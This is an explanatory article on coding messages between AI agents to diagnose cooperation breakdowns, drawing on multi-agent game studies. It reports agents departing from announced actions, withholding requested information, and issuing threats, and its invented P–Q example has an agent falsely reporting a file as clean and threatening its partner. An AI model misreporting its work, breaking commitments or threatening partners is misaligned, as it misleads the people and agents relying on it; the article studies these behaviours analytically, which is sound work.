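# Classifying agents' messages to find out why their cooperation broke down

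## Why a failed outcome does not reveal its cause

Message coding means sorting the messages that people or AI agents write to one another into types, such as proposals, promises, threats, concessions and false statements. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. Researchers compare the coded messages with what the agents then did, often to learn why cooperation broke down even though the group had talked things over. A breakdown is an interaction that ends worse for the group than an outcome the agents could have reached together.

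Cooperation can break down for three reasons. In miscoordination, the agents wanted compatible outcomes but their beliefs or actions did not fit together, as when two friends wait for each other at different entrances. In conflict, at least one agent acted against the joint outcome because it preferred something else. In a competence failure, an agent could not do what it intended.

### Similar results, different causes

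The size of a failure is a poor guide to its cause. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of one language model could help each other at no disadvantage to themselves. Each copy always had two tasks open, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other copies held at the start. All ten were told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it lacked, sending whatever anyone requested and submitting finished tasks immediately. Groups of GPT-5-mini reached 38.6% of that ceiling, and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups reached 30.5%.

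The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, Gemini-2.5-Flash rose to 86.4% of the ceiling, while GPT-5-mini fell to 18.6%. When the system answered all the requests and the agents only had to ask and submit, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 25.6% and GPT-5-mini reached 95.3%. Gemini-2.5-Flash passed on what its partners asked for but was bad at the task, while GPT-5-mini was good at the task but did not pass on what its partners asked for.

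The remedies for the two kinds of failure also differed. Spelling out the best procedure roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld.

Simple unwillingness does not easily explain why GPT-5-mini did worse with perfect requests than with its own, or why o3-mini, which had answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, dropped from 50.4% to 17.2% of the ceiling. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed how these models behaved. The experiment provides stronger evidence about which half of the exchange failed than about why it failed.

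### How the causes differ, and how they mix

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. It adds collusion for settings, such as markets, where nobody outside the group wants the agents to cooperate. Two team-mates who win or lose together share a goal. Two players competing for a prize that only one can win have different goals, even though both want the same thing.

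Their example of miscoordination is a driving simulation. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Neither model had an incentive to block the ambulance, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

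Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting (one where interests partly agree and partly clash) that is off the Pareto frontier. An outcome is off that frontier if some change would make one agent better off and none worse off. The definition includes both wars and overfished lakes, and they acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly.

The narrower, motive-based sense of conflict is more useful for reading transcripts. Three herders on a common pasture might each be glad to hold back if the others did, but wrongly expect the others to cheat. This is conflict under the objective-based definition because their interests differ, but miscoordination under the motive-based one because a false belief prevented an outcome that all three would have accepted. Hammond and colleagues treat failures of plain incompetence separately from both.

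Real cases can mix the causes. Hammond and colleagues write that miscoordination can occur when interests overlap heavily but are not identical, and they list private information as a source of both failures. They also describe parties who make incompatible demands on a resource, even though they could divide it in several acceptable ways. Each party wants the larger share, and they also fail to settle on one division, so neither label alone covers the case.

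A failure of competence can also lead to a failure of coordination. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes errors that start with one unreliable agent and spread through a network as each agent believes the previous one's mistake. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study that included "hidden-profile" tasks, in which one member of the group holds facts that the others need. Groups of Claude agents failed to use those facts, and accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. A wrong answer might mean that the agent holding the facts did not realise the others lacked them, or that the group heard the facts but could not reason with them.

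### Cheap talk

Most of the messages at issue are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that the listener cannot verify them. They can still affect payoffs indirectly, because listeners act on them. According to Farrell and Rabin, whether listeners should believe a statement of intent depends on two properties. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what it announced once the listener believes it.

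A message about the sender's plans is easier to believe if the sender would want to carry out the plan once believed, and would want to be believed only if the message were true. "I'm off to Eatery 2", from someone who wants company at dinner, meets both conditions. A promise of high effort in a prisoner's dilemma meets neither, because each side does better by slacking whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag meets only the first. Two hunters do best by hunting stag together, but a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still gains if the other hunts stag, earning 8 instead of the 7 each would earn if both caught rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk is useless in this game. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but still suspected that talk would help a good deal.

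### One transcript, two games

Suppose three players each promise to give 5, and each then gives 0. What this means depends on the game. Two games that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used to test language models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* show how much the meaning can differ.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied weakest-link games in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In one such game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns 3 × the lowest effort in the group − 2 × their own effort. If three players promise 5 but all choose 0, each earns 0 instead of the 15 − 10 = 5 they would have earned by keeping their word.

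In a public goods game, each player starts with 5 tokens and puts any number of them into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and shares it equally among the players. Suppose three players promise to contribute all their tokens, but none of them contributes any, so each ends with the original 5. If all three had kept their word, the pool of 15 would have grown to 22.5 and each would have earned 7.5.

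One player's payoffs look like this:

| Game and choice | Both others give 5 | Both others give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, give 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Weakest link, give 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public goods, give 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Public goods, give 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the public goods game, breaking the promise gains 2.5 whatever the others do, because each token in the pool returns only half a token to its giver. In the weakest-link game, breaking it loses 5 if the others keep their word and saves 10 if they do not. If a player in the weakest-link game believes that both others will give 5 with probability *p*, and that otherwise someone will give 0, then giving 5 earns 15*p* − 10 on average. Giving 0 always earns 0, so giving 5 is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A player who has no wish to exploit anyone, but who sees a 40% chance that someone will give 0, therefore gives 0 too. The messages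 and actions are identical in the two games, but only in the public goods game could a player gain by cheating partners who would keep their word.

The same contrast appears in the models' behaviour. In three-player games, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each departed from their announcements in 83% of cases in both games. Shi and colleagues class all of these departures in the public goods game as selfish, meaning that they raised the player's payoff at the group's expense, and all of those in the weakest-link game as "win-win", meaning that the player gained and the group did not lose. A player that ignored its own announcement and chose the best reply to everyone else's would depart at the same rate, five times in six.

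These classes are defined on the assumption that the other players do as they announced. Under that assumption, the three zeros in the weakest-link example would count as "sabotaging" even if every player was only guarding against the others, because each zero leaves both the player and the group worse off.

The payoffs in the public goods game don't show why cooperation failed either. Farrell and Rabin point to evidence that people in a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other side does. Such a player may give 0 because they expect the others to give 0. A reader can use the rules of the game to estimate how plausible conflict is, but needs the transcript to revise that estimate.

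### What a sign is worth

How far it should move the estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears under one cause than under another. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, set out the arithmetic for forensic evidence. The ratio runs from zero to infinity, and at 1 the sign supports both explanations equally. It multiplies the odds that held before:

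posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that broken promises occur in 80% of conflict cases and 40% of miscoordination cases. Observing a broken promise then doubles the odds of conflict relative to miscoordination. If the two causes were equally common beforehand, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of conflict, a probability of about 67%. If miscoordination was four times as common as conflict, it remains twice as likely after the broken promise is observed. The 80% figure is not enough on its own, because a broken promise would not change the odds if it were just as frequent under miscoordination. With three possible causes, the analyst also needs the frequency under competence failure.

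What a sign is evidence for can differ from what it appears to mean. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, firearm examiners judged whether pairs of cartridge cases came from the same gun. For one make of pistol, they answered "inconclusive" on 56 of 454 pairs from the same gun and on 178 of 451 pairs from different guns. By those raw counts, an "inconclusive" answer favours "different guns" by about 3 to 1, even though the examiner chose neither conclusion.

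Conversely, evidence that fits an explanation perfectly may do little to support it. In *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, Fairfield and Charman (2025) discuss the Australian government's refusal to ratify the Kyoto climate treaty, which it justified by pointing to America's absence. We would expect this justification if governments hold back for fear that others will free-ride. But a pro-business government with domestic reasons to refuse might well have given the same one, so Fairfield and Charman count the evidence as only weak to moderate.

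Three broken promises, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, give a combined ratio of 8 only if the players' choices are independent of one another given the cause. The Anthropic study in *Guardrails Between Agents* found that agents running on the same model make correlated choices, so if the three players are copies of one model, the second and third broken promises may add little evidence.

### From messages to a cause

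The procedure has four steps: coding the messages, recording the actions, comparing the two, and inferring the cause. Each step can introduce its own errors.

Coding goes wrong when a message falls on the boundary between categories. One coder may read "I'll try to give 5" as a promise and another as a forecast, and that choice affects the comparison that follows.

Records of actions show what took effect, which may differ from what the agent intended. In Yadav and colleagues' game, o3 submitted only 44.6% of the tasks for which it held every piece, and the log looks the same whether the agent overlooked a task or deliberately withheld it. The experimenter's rules can also affect the record. Shi and colleagues asked each model five times per case, took the most frequent answer as its action, and broke ties between numbers by choosing the smallest. For Qwen3-30B, no answer came up more than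 twice in 21.6% of cases, so the tie-break may have contributed to some of its low numbers.

Comparing messages with actions can pair a message with an action it did not cover. An agent that says "I'll give 5 if you do" does not break a promise by giving less when its partner gives nothing, and a later message may have replaced an earlier plan. The neutral word for a mismatch is "deviation", which means an action that differs from the one the agent announced or promised, whatever the reason. Shi and colleagues call every deviation a lie, although in their experiment the researchers assigned the announcements and the models chose only the actions. To lie in the ordinary sense, a speaker must believe a statement is false and make it in order to be believed.

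At the last step, the analyst may stop at the first cause that fits. Fairfield and Charman looked at 56 articles offering causal explanations in two leading journals of environmental politics. Only 10 made some effort to weigh rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none asked which explanation made the evidence more likely. To answer that question, an analyst needs to know how often each sign appears under each cause. Those frequencies have to come from cases whose cause is known independently, such as experiments that fix the payoffs or automate one side of an exchange. Without them, analysts have to estimate the likelihoods by judgement, and two careful readers of the same transcript can reach different odds.

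## How to define proposals, promises, threats, concessions and false statements

Before coders can check whether an agent kept a promise, they have to agree on what a promise is, so they use a codebook of shared definitions, rules and examples. The definitions here start from speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking. Its founder, J. L. Austin, argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one. John Searle listed the conditions for a promise in *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker talks about something it will do in the future. The hearer would like the speaker to do it, and it is not obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker intends to do it, and takes on an obligation to do it by speaking.

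A codebook's definition of a promise should not require that the speaker intends to keep it. Both philosophers recognised that an insincere promise is still a promise. Coders who had to judge sincerity would also be tempted to infer it from what the speaker did next, and the count of broken promises would then leave out the worst betrayals.

| Type | Speaker | Hearer | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
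| Proposal | Wants an answer and has no obligation until one comes | Can accept, refuse or suggest something else | An action for the hearer, or for both sides |
| Promise | Takes on an obligation, sincerely or not | Presumably wants the action | A future action of the speaker's own |
| Threat | Would rather not have to carry it out | Presumably wants to avoid it | An action of the speaker's own that depends on what the hearer does |
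| Concession | Has an earlier position on record | Gains from the change | A new position closer to the hearer's |
| False statement | May or may not know that it is wrong | May rely on it | A claim about the past or present that the facts contradict |

### Telling each type from its neighbours

"I'll give 5" is a promise. "I'll probably give 5" is a prediction, and "I'm planning to give 5" reports an intention. The hearer learns about the speaker's next move from all three, but only the promise gives the hearer grounds for complaint if the speaker gives 0. "Let's all give 5" is a proposal, because the speaker describes what everyone should do and waits for an answer.

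Researchers define promises differently. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) counted any statement of intent as a promise, so "I'm planning to" would qualify. In *CAT*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) describe a tool that has language models apply a researcher's codebook. Their sample rule is narrower and counts a statement as a promise only if the sender commits to a future action, which excludes requests, predictions and expressions of hope. The broad rule is easier to apply, but it is less useful for studying breakdowns because it groups agents that gave their word with agents that mentioned a plan and later changed it.

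The standard account of threats is Thomas Schelling's in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a threat, the speaker announces an action that they would rather not carry out if the hearer doesn't comply. For example, a supplier who says it will stop all deliveries unless the customer pays more would lose sales by doing so. If the speaker would do the thing anyway, the message is a warning, because the speaker is only informing the hearer of what will happen. Schelling also noted that the speaker has to give something up when a promise works or a threat fails.

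Applying this test requires knowing the speaker's preferences, which the words may not reveal. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. In each round, defecting earned 37 points if the partner cooperated and 17 if the partner defected, while cooperating earned 30 and 0 respectively. Suppose a player says "if you defect, I'll defect next round". Defecting earns more in that next round whatever the partner does, so following through hurts the speaker only if forgiveness would have restored cooperation. Whether the message is a threat or a warning therefore depends on what the speaker expects the partner to do after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos put all such messages into one category, "punishment threat". This is sensible for coders who see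 only text, but the category includes some messages that Schelling would have called warnings.

Coders cannot recognise a concession from a single message. "I'd settle for 60" is a concession if the agent had asked for 70, an opening demand if it had asked for nothing, and a higher demand if it had earlier offered to take 50. Coders therefore need a running record of each side's latest position on each issue. Bargaining Process Analysis, a scheme that Charles Walcott and Terrence Hopmann developed in the 1970s for negotiation transcripts, has categories that depend on such a record. An initiation puts forward a new position, an accommodation moves towards the other side, and a retraction takes back something already offered. The scheme has separate codes for threats and promises.

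A clarification can look like any of these message types. "By 60 I meant 60 before tax" doesn't change the speaker's position if the speaker meant "before tax" all along. If the earlier message could have either meaning, the coder has to choose between labeling the new one a clarification or a retraction, and the codebook should specify which label to use.

False statements are the easiest type of message to check, but also the easiest to overinterpret. "The file is clean" is false if the file is not clean when the agent sends the message, but calling it a lie also requires evidence of what the agent believed and intended. A promise is neither true nor false when the agent makes it. An agent that says "I'll give 5", means it, and changes its plan an hour later has deviated from its promise without lying. An agent that never meant to give 5 lied about its intention, but its message and action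 are the same as the first agent's. Coders should therefore record the promise and the deviation, and judge whether the agent lied only when they have other evidence.

Some sincere promises are also impossible to keep. Burgess (2026) points out in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that an agent might promise seats to 150 passengers when there are only 100, either by accident or on purpose. The message is a promise in both cases, but if the agent overpromised by accident, the resulting breakdown is a competence failure.

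### Hard cases

"I'll cooperate if you do" commits the speaker only if the hearer cooperates. In promise theory, a notation for what independent agents offer to and accept from one another, Burgess treats a conditional promise as incomplete until the promiser also signals that it will accept the condition when it is met. This works well when one agent delivers first, but players in a prisoner's dilemma choose at the same time, so neither can check the condition before acting. Anwar and Georgalos code a message as conditional cooperation if a single sentence states both the speaker's own intended action and the condition that the partner cooperates. When they compare these messages with choices, they expect the speaker to cooperate in the first round, before the partner has done anything. A cautious player who says "I'll cooperate if you do" but defects in the first round because it doubts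 the partner will cooperate would count as having broken its word.

"Let's both pick A" is a proposal. In Burgess's theory, an agent can promise only its own behaviour, and half of this message concerns someone else's. Anwar and Georgalos code it as a cooperation proposal, but they exclude "if we both pick A we each get 30", which describes payoffs without suggesting an action. Proposals are often hard to tell apart from promises. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, player A could take a safe payment of $5 for each player or trust player B. Player B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times in six. One B wrote that A should choose to trust and "I should choose 'roll'". The researchers coded this as empty talk, their name for any message without a promise. Another B also described trusting and rolling as the best plan for both,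 but added "So I'm a roller if you're in", which they coded as a promise. The first B rolled and the second did not.

Silence after a proposal might mean consent, refusal or that nobody read the message. The safest code is "no reply", kept separate from acceptance and refusal. Charness and Dufwenberg gave silence its own category, but grouped it with empty talk when they compared players who had promised with those who had not. The CAT tool lets researchers either leave an empty message uncoded or have the model code it, which will usually produce a zero for every category. Counting silent players also changes the percentages. In the two-person conversations that Anwar and Georgalos recorded, 421 (45%) of the 932 speakers who wrote anything made a promise. Those 932 came from 538 conversations, so in 144 of them only one partner wrote. Including the silent partners lowers the share to 39%.

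A bare "ok" is nearly as hard to classify as silence. Anwar and Georgalos code it as an acceptance only if the partner's text contains a plan to accept. Wegener (2021), in *How to Analyze Communication Data from Laboratory Experiments*, notes that "okay" can be a promise or empty talk depending on the question it answers, and recommends dropping messages with identical wording but different labels before training a classifier. This gives the classifier cleaner examples, but it also removes the messages that agreements often depend on.

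Suppose an agent reports "Done, the file is in the folder" and the folder is empty. The report is a false statement about the past, even if the agent had earlier promised to deliver the file. If the upload returned an error before the agent sent its report, the agent had information that contradicted the report but may have failed to use it. If the upload returned a success message and the server then lost the file, the agent made an honest mistake. The coder should mark the statement as false in both cases and note what information the agent had received before it sent the report.

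Threats can also be phrased as advice: "You may want to answer by noon. It would be a pity if the slot went to someone else." To tell a threat from a warning, coders can check who controls the bad outcome. This message is probably a threat if the speaker assigns the slots, but it is a warning if a third party does. Coders can't tell which from the sentence alone, so the codebook needs a short description of what each agent is able to do.

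### Adapting a codebook from one game to another

A codebook written for one game does not transfer automatically to another. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) reports that Arad, Hugh-Jones and Penczynski adapted the trust game's promise scheme to a public goods game in 2024. They kept the two labels, promise and empty talk, but applied them to a different situation. In the trust game, the only promise that matters is B's promise to roll, although one player A did promise to trust. In a public goods game, every player can promise to contribute any amount. A coder has to decide whether "I'll put something in" is a promise and, if so, whether a contribution of 1 token keeps it.

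According to Çelebi and Penczynski, a full codebook explains the experiment, defines the categories, gives worked examples and sets out any theory the categories depend on. In the three codebooks they studied, the definition of a category typically had 6 to 15 bullet points covering what to include, edge cases and boundary rules. The promise codebook also had 21 worked examples. These examples greatly improved how well GPT-5.4 matched the human coders, even when the model already had the full definitions.

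Charness and Dufwenberg's published messages show why examples help. One B wrote, in effect, that if the die came up 2 to 6, A would have to give $5 to a stranger, and drew a line for A to sign. The researchers coded this as a promise, although the message asks A for a commitment and only implies that B will roll. Another B, who apparently thought the game had several rounds, announced that it would not roll at first but would roll every time after that. Although this is a statement of intent, the researchers coded it as empty talk, presumably because A would not want the announced action. That B then rolled, which was better for A, so a deviation from an announcement need not hurt anyone.

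Another approach is to ask many readers what a message means. In *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, Houser and Xiao (2010) paid evaluators when their label matched the one most other evaluators had chosen. This measures how people would ordinarily understand the message, so it is the right method when cooperation may have broken down because the hearer misunderstood. It is less useful for deciding whether the speaker lied, because a speaker can mean something that most readers would miss.

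### Choices that change the counts

The same messages can produce very different totals depending on the episode, the stretch of communication that receives one set of codes. An episode might be a single message, everything one speaker wrote before a decision, or the whole conversation. Anwar and Georgalos coded each speaker's part of a conversation separately and also reported figures for whole conversations. When people chatted with GPT-5.2 once before a game, the percentages were:

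| Type | GPT-5.2 | People | All speakers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 97.5 | 39.0 | 68.3 | 97.5 |
| Threat of punishment | 95.5 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 95.5 |
| Proposal to cooperate | 52.4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 73.3 |

The last column shows that almost every conversation contained a promise and a threat, but the model made nearly all the threats, and the people promised far less often than the combined figure for all speakers suggests. Counting by speaker is usually better for working out why cooperation failed, because the analyst has to compare each agent's words with its own actions. Agreements are better counted by conversation, since they need contributions from both sides.

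The CAT tool can also inflate counts, because it groups the rows of a dataset into episodes, codes each episode, and copies the result back to every row. If a conversation of ten messages contains one promise, all ten rows can end up with a 1 in the promise column, and an analyst who adds up the rows would count ten promises.

Coders must also decide whether a message can have more than one code. In the chats before a game, 45.3% of speakers offered conditional cooperation, and 93% of those speakers (42.2% of all speakers) also threatened punishment. Allowing only one code per speaker would mean discarding either the promise or the threat from almost everyone who offered conditional cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos allow any combination of their twelve communication categories, but assign each speaker one strategy label according to a fixed order of priority. They code "I'll switch to B next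 round" followed by "and stay there" as permanent punishment, because a statement of permanence takes priority over a statement of timing.

Some messages need a code for their type and a record of when the promised action is due. After cooperation has broken down, a player might announce that it will defect this round and return to cooperation next round if the partner cooperates. This is an offer to repair the relationship, and the player keeps to it by defecting now. Anwar and Georgalos found that players cooperated immediately after only 49.3% of such repair messages, which they point out is not a failure to comply. Coders who record only "promise to cooperate" would wrongly count many of these messages as broken promises.

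Coders can classify a message by what its words mean on their own (literal coding) or by what they meant in that conversation (contextual coding). Literal coding is easier to repeat, but it misses shorthand and indirect speech. Baranski and colleagues give the example of "15–15" in a bargaining game, which players understand as an equal split but which means nothing to an outsider. Contextual coding recovers such meanings but requires more judgement. Anwar and Georgalos take an intermediate approach, in which coders classify one speaker at a time and use the partner's text only to interpret what that speaker meant.

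Researchers must also decide what to hide from the coders. Coders may read "I'll see what I can do" as a sincere promise if they know that the agent later cooperated, and as a hollow one if they know that it defected. Messages would then seem to predict actions partly because the coders had used the actions to classify the messages. Anwar and Georgalos hid the treatment, the speaker's identity, the actions and the outcomes. The CAT tool lets researchers include the players' actions in the model's input. This may help the model interpret references to earlier rounds, but researchers who want to test whether promises predict actions should leave out the action that follows each message.

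Hindsight matters most for borderline messages. In one version of their experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg coded 24 messages as promises, and 18 of the senders (75%) rolled. Of the 18 players who sent empty talk or nothing, 10 rolled (56%). Two of the promises are debatable, the message about giving $5 to a stranger and one that ended "I'll try my best". Both senders rolled. Moving both messages to the other group changes the rates to 73% and 60%, narrowing the gap from 19 percentage points to 13. The researchers say their overall pattern holds under other classifications, and the gap was much larger in a second version of the game. Anyone recoding the published list should still cover the columns that show what the players chose.

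Coders can't be completely blind when they label some types of message. They need to know the earlier positions to identify a concession, and the facts to identify a false statement. A workable rule is to show them everything up to and including the message, and nothing after it. Coders should then work through each transcript in order, because a later message such as "why did you do that?" reveals what happened in between.

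### One exchange, two codings

An invented example brings these choices together. Two AI agents, P and Q, must divide 100 hours of machine time, and Q must first clean a data file that both need. At noon each agent submits a split. If the splits differ, neither agent gets any time. P sends the odd-numbered messages and Q the even-numbered ones. Two coders classify the messages. The first follows the literal meaning and gives each message at most one code. The second uses context and allows several. Both see the system's log up to the time of each message, but not what the agents submitted.

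| | Message | Literal, one code | Contextual, several codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need 70 hours. Can you take 30 and clean the file?" | Proposal | Proposal |
| 2 | "I can clean it by ten. 30 hours is too few for me." | None | Promise |
| 3 | "Let's say 60–40, then." | Proposal | Proposal, concession |
| 4 | "OK." | None | Promise |
| 5 | "The 60 doesn't include two hours for testing." | None | Retraction |
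| 6 | "You may want to drop the testing. Odd splits tend not to go through." | None | Threat |
| 7 | "Fine, 60 in total. Is the file ready?" | Concession | Concession |
| 8 | "Yes, it's clean and in the folder." | False statement | False statement |

The coders agree on message 1, which asks Q to accept a division and do a task. In message 2, Q says "I can clean it by ten," which literally states what Q can do. The contextual coder records a promise because P had just asked for the file, and this is an ordinary way of agreeing to a request.

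Message 3 lowers P's demand from 70 to 60. The literal coder also recognises this as a concession, but can assign only one code, and the codebook ranks proposals above concessions. Message 4 is just "ok" again, which could mean "I accept" or "I've read that". The contextual coder applies Anwar and Georgalos's rule, finds in message 3 a plan that "ok" could be accepting, and codes the reply as a promise to submit 60–40.

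Message 5 is either a clarification or a retraction, depending on what "60" covered. The literal coder accepts P's statement that the testing hours were always separate. The contextual coder notes that 60 and 40 already add up to 100, leaving no room for two more hours, and concludes that P has raised its demand to 62. Message 7 is a concession under both readings, since P moves from 62 back to 60.

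Message 6 can be read as a threat, although it is worded as advice. A split fails only if the two agents submit different numbers, and Q controls one of the submissions. Carrying out the threat would also leave Q worse off, as Schelling's definition requires, because Q would lose its own hours by refusing to match P. The literal coder could fairly reply that Q might only be pointing out that 62 and 40 do not add up to 100.

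According to the log, the cleaning program had stopped with an error twenty minutes before message 8, so both coders classify the message as a false statement. They don't classify it as a lie, because the log does not record whether the error notice had reached Q.

The coders now learn that P submitted 60–40 and Q submitted 50–50, so neither agent got any time. In the literal coding, Q made no promises and so broke none. The agents never settled on a split, so the breakdown looks like miscoordination. In the contextual coding, Q made two promises and one threat, then broke both promises, which looks more like conflict. Even then, the file may be unclean because the program crashed.

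The contextual coder also has to decide whether Q's "OK" was still in force at noon. Q had accepted 60–40 before P asked for the testing hours and never repeated its acceptance after P withdrew the request. If message 5 reopened the negotiation, Q broke no promise about the split under the contextual coding either.

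## How far human and automated coders agree

The two coders of P and Q's exchange gave identical codes to only three of the eight messages, mainly because they followed different rules. Coders who share a codebook agree more often, but part of their agreement is luck. Two people who each label a random 90% of messages "not a threat" will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa takes out the luck:

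kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as in their actual coding. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 breakdowns are conflicts, and that a coder is right about 90% of the conflicts and 90% of the rest:

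| | Conflict | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder says conflict | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Coder says something else | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The coder matches the true label in 900 of 1,000 cases, so observed agreement is 0.90. Conflict makes up 10% of the true labels and 18% of the coder's, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.756. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or about 0.59. A coder that never used the label "conflict" would also agree with the true labels 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

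Wegener recommends a common convention that counts kappa above 0.60 as "substantial" agreement and kappa above 0.80 as "almost perfect". The coder in the example falls just short of substantial, and half of the 180 breakdowns it labels as conflicts are something else. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. The same coder would score 0.80 if half of all breakdowns were conflicts, and 0.14 if only 1% were.

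A single kappa can't show which way a coder errs. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a rule-based program that looks for problems in the logs of AI agents. The program matched a human on 24 of 27 cases (89%), with a kappa of 0.61, almost the same figures as in the example. But it never raised a false alarm, and it missed three of the six problems the human found. The program would therefore make problems look half as common as they are, while the coder in the example would make conflict look 80% more common than it is.

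Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose in more situations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Haman (2026) notes in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that it works for any number of coders and for ordered or numerical codes as well as plain categories. For example, if coders record how much a player promised to give, alpha can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 0 and 5.

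### Reliability and validity

Coding is reliable if different coders give the same codes, and valid if the codes are right. The worked example compared a coder's codes with the true labels, which researchers rarely have. They usually compare two coders with each other, but both coders can make the same mistake. If both code every "I'll try" as a promise, their kappa may be perfect even if group members say it to avoid promising.

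Errors do more harm when they correlate with something the researcher is studying. Haman cites a study of interviews in which language models' errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics. A similar problem could arise with AI agents if a coder mistakes bluntness for threat and one model writes more bluntly than the others. That model would appear to make more threats, and a second coder who made the same mistake would agree with the first.

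### Paying people to agree

In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, one of the two researchers coded all the messages. Wegener reports that Houser and Xiao criticised this approach as subjective. A researcher who expects promises to matter may be too ready to find them. Houser and Xiao instead proposed a game that pays outside evaluators for matching the majority. They compared it with self-classification and ordinary content analysis, and suggested that its advantages might come from the payments.

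The payments give evaluators a reason to read carefully, but they reward the answer most others give, so they are a poor way to identify causes. If most evaluators assume that people break promises out of greed, an evaluator who notices that a player was only guarding against the other players will earn more by answering "greed" too.

Some evidence favours paying coders to match each other. Çelebi and Penczynski cite earlier work in which coders paid this way responded more to small changes in the instructions, which helps if the instructions are good. The method needs many evaluators, so it is expensive for large datasets, and Wegener observes that many later experimenters have used fewer than Houser and Xiao did.

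A researcher had originally coded the messages in the trust game. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) asked three student assistants to code them again. By majority, the assistants found promises from 55 of the 91 players, compared with 48 in the original coding, and kappa between the two codings was 0.80. The original coder was stricter than the assistants, but players who made promises were much more likely to cooperate under either coding.

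### Language models as coders

Researchers automated this work before capable language models existed. Wegener recounts that in 2019 Stefan Penczynski had assistants classify messages by how many steps of strategic reasoning they showed, then trained a random forest (a program that combines the votes of many decision trees) to do the same. Wegener trained a commercial text classifier on Charness and Dufwenberg's messages and largely reproduced the human coding of another trust game. Both methods learn from messages that people have already coded, whereas a modern language model can start with only the codebook.

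Baranski and colleagues tested whether such models could replace their assistants. Their 1,202 episodes came from the trust game, a game in which leaders wrote to their groups to raise effort, and a game in which three players bargained over a sum of money. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-Chat each coded every episode five times, using the same materials as the assistants. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer, then the majority answer across the three models. The models took about 7.5 hours and cost $185, while the assistants worked for 67 hours over more than five weeks and cost over $1,000.

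The researchers called the models reliable if their codings differed from the assistants' no more than two separate human codings differed from each other, and if replacing the assistants with the models left the conclusions about messages and behaviour unchanged.

On the first criterion, kappa averaged 0.750 between the models and the assistants, and 0.682 between the assistants and the original coders. The difference was not statistically significant. The original coders had worked from different instructions, which may have lowered their agreement with the assistants, so the researchers also compared individual coders who had the same instructions. Pairs of assistants averaged 0.668, and pairs of one assistant and one model averaged 0.681.

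For the second criterion, 12 statistical tests from the three original studies were repeated. Effects based on the models' codes and the assistants' codes had the same direction in all 12 tests and agreed on statistical significance in 10. The assistants' codes and the original human codes agreed on significance in only 9. In the bargaining game, talk about competition was linked to the kind of deal the players reached when the assistants' codes were used, but not with the original codes. Kappa between the two human codings was 0.398 for that category, so a finding there depended on who did the coding.

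The models often misread shorthand. Bargainers wrote things like "50-50 me you?", meaning that two players should split the money and leave the third with nothing. The human assistants found such two-player deals discussed in 40.0% of conversations, but the models found them in only 20.5%, and agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.462. Adding clear examples to the instructions didn't help (0.420), and having the models rewrite their own instructions helped little (0.489). Explaining the shorthand raised kappa to 0.758.

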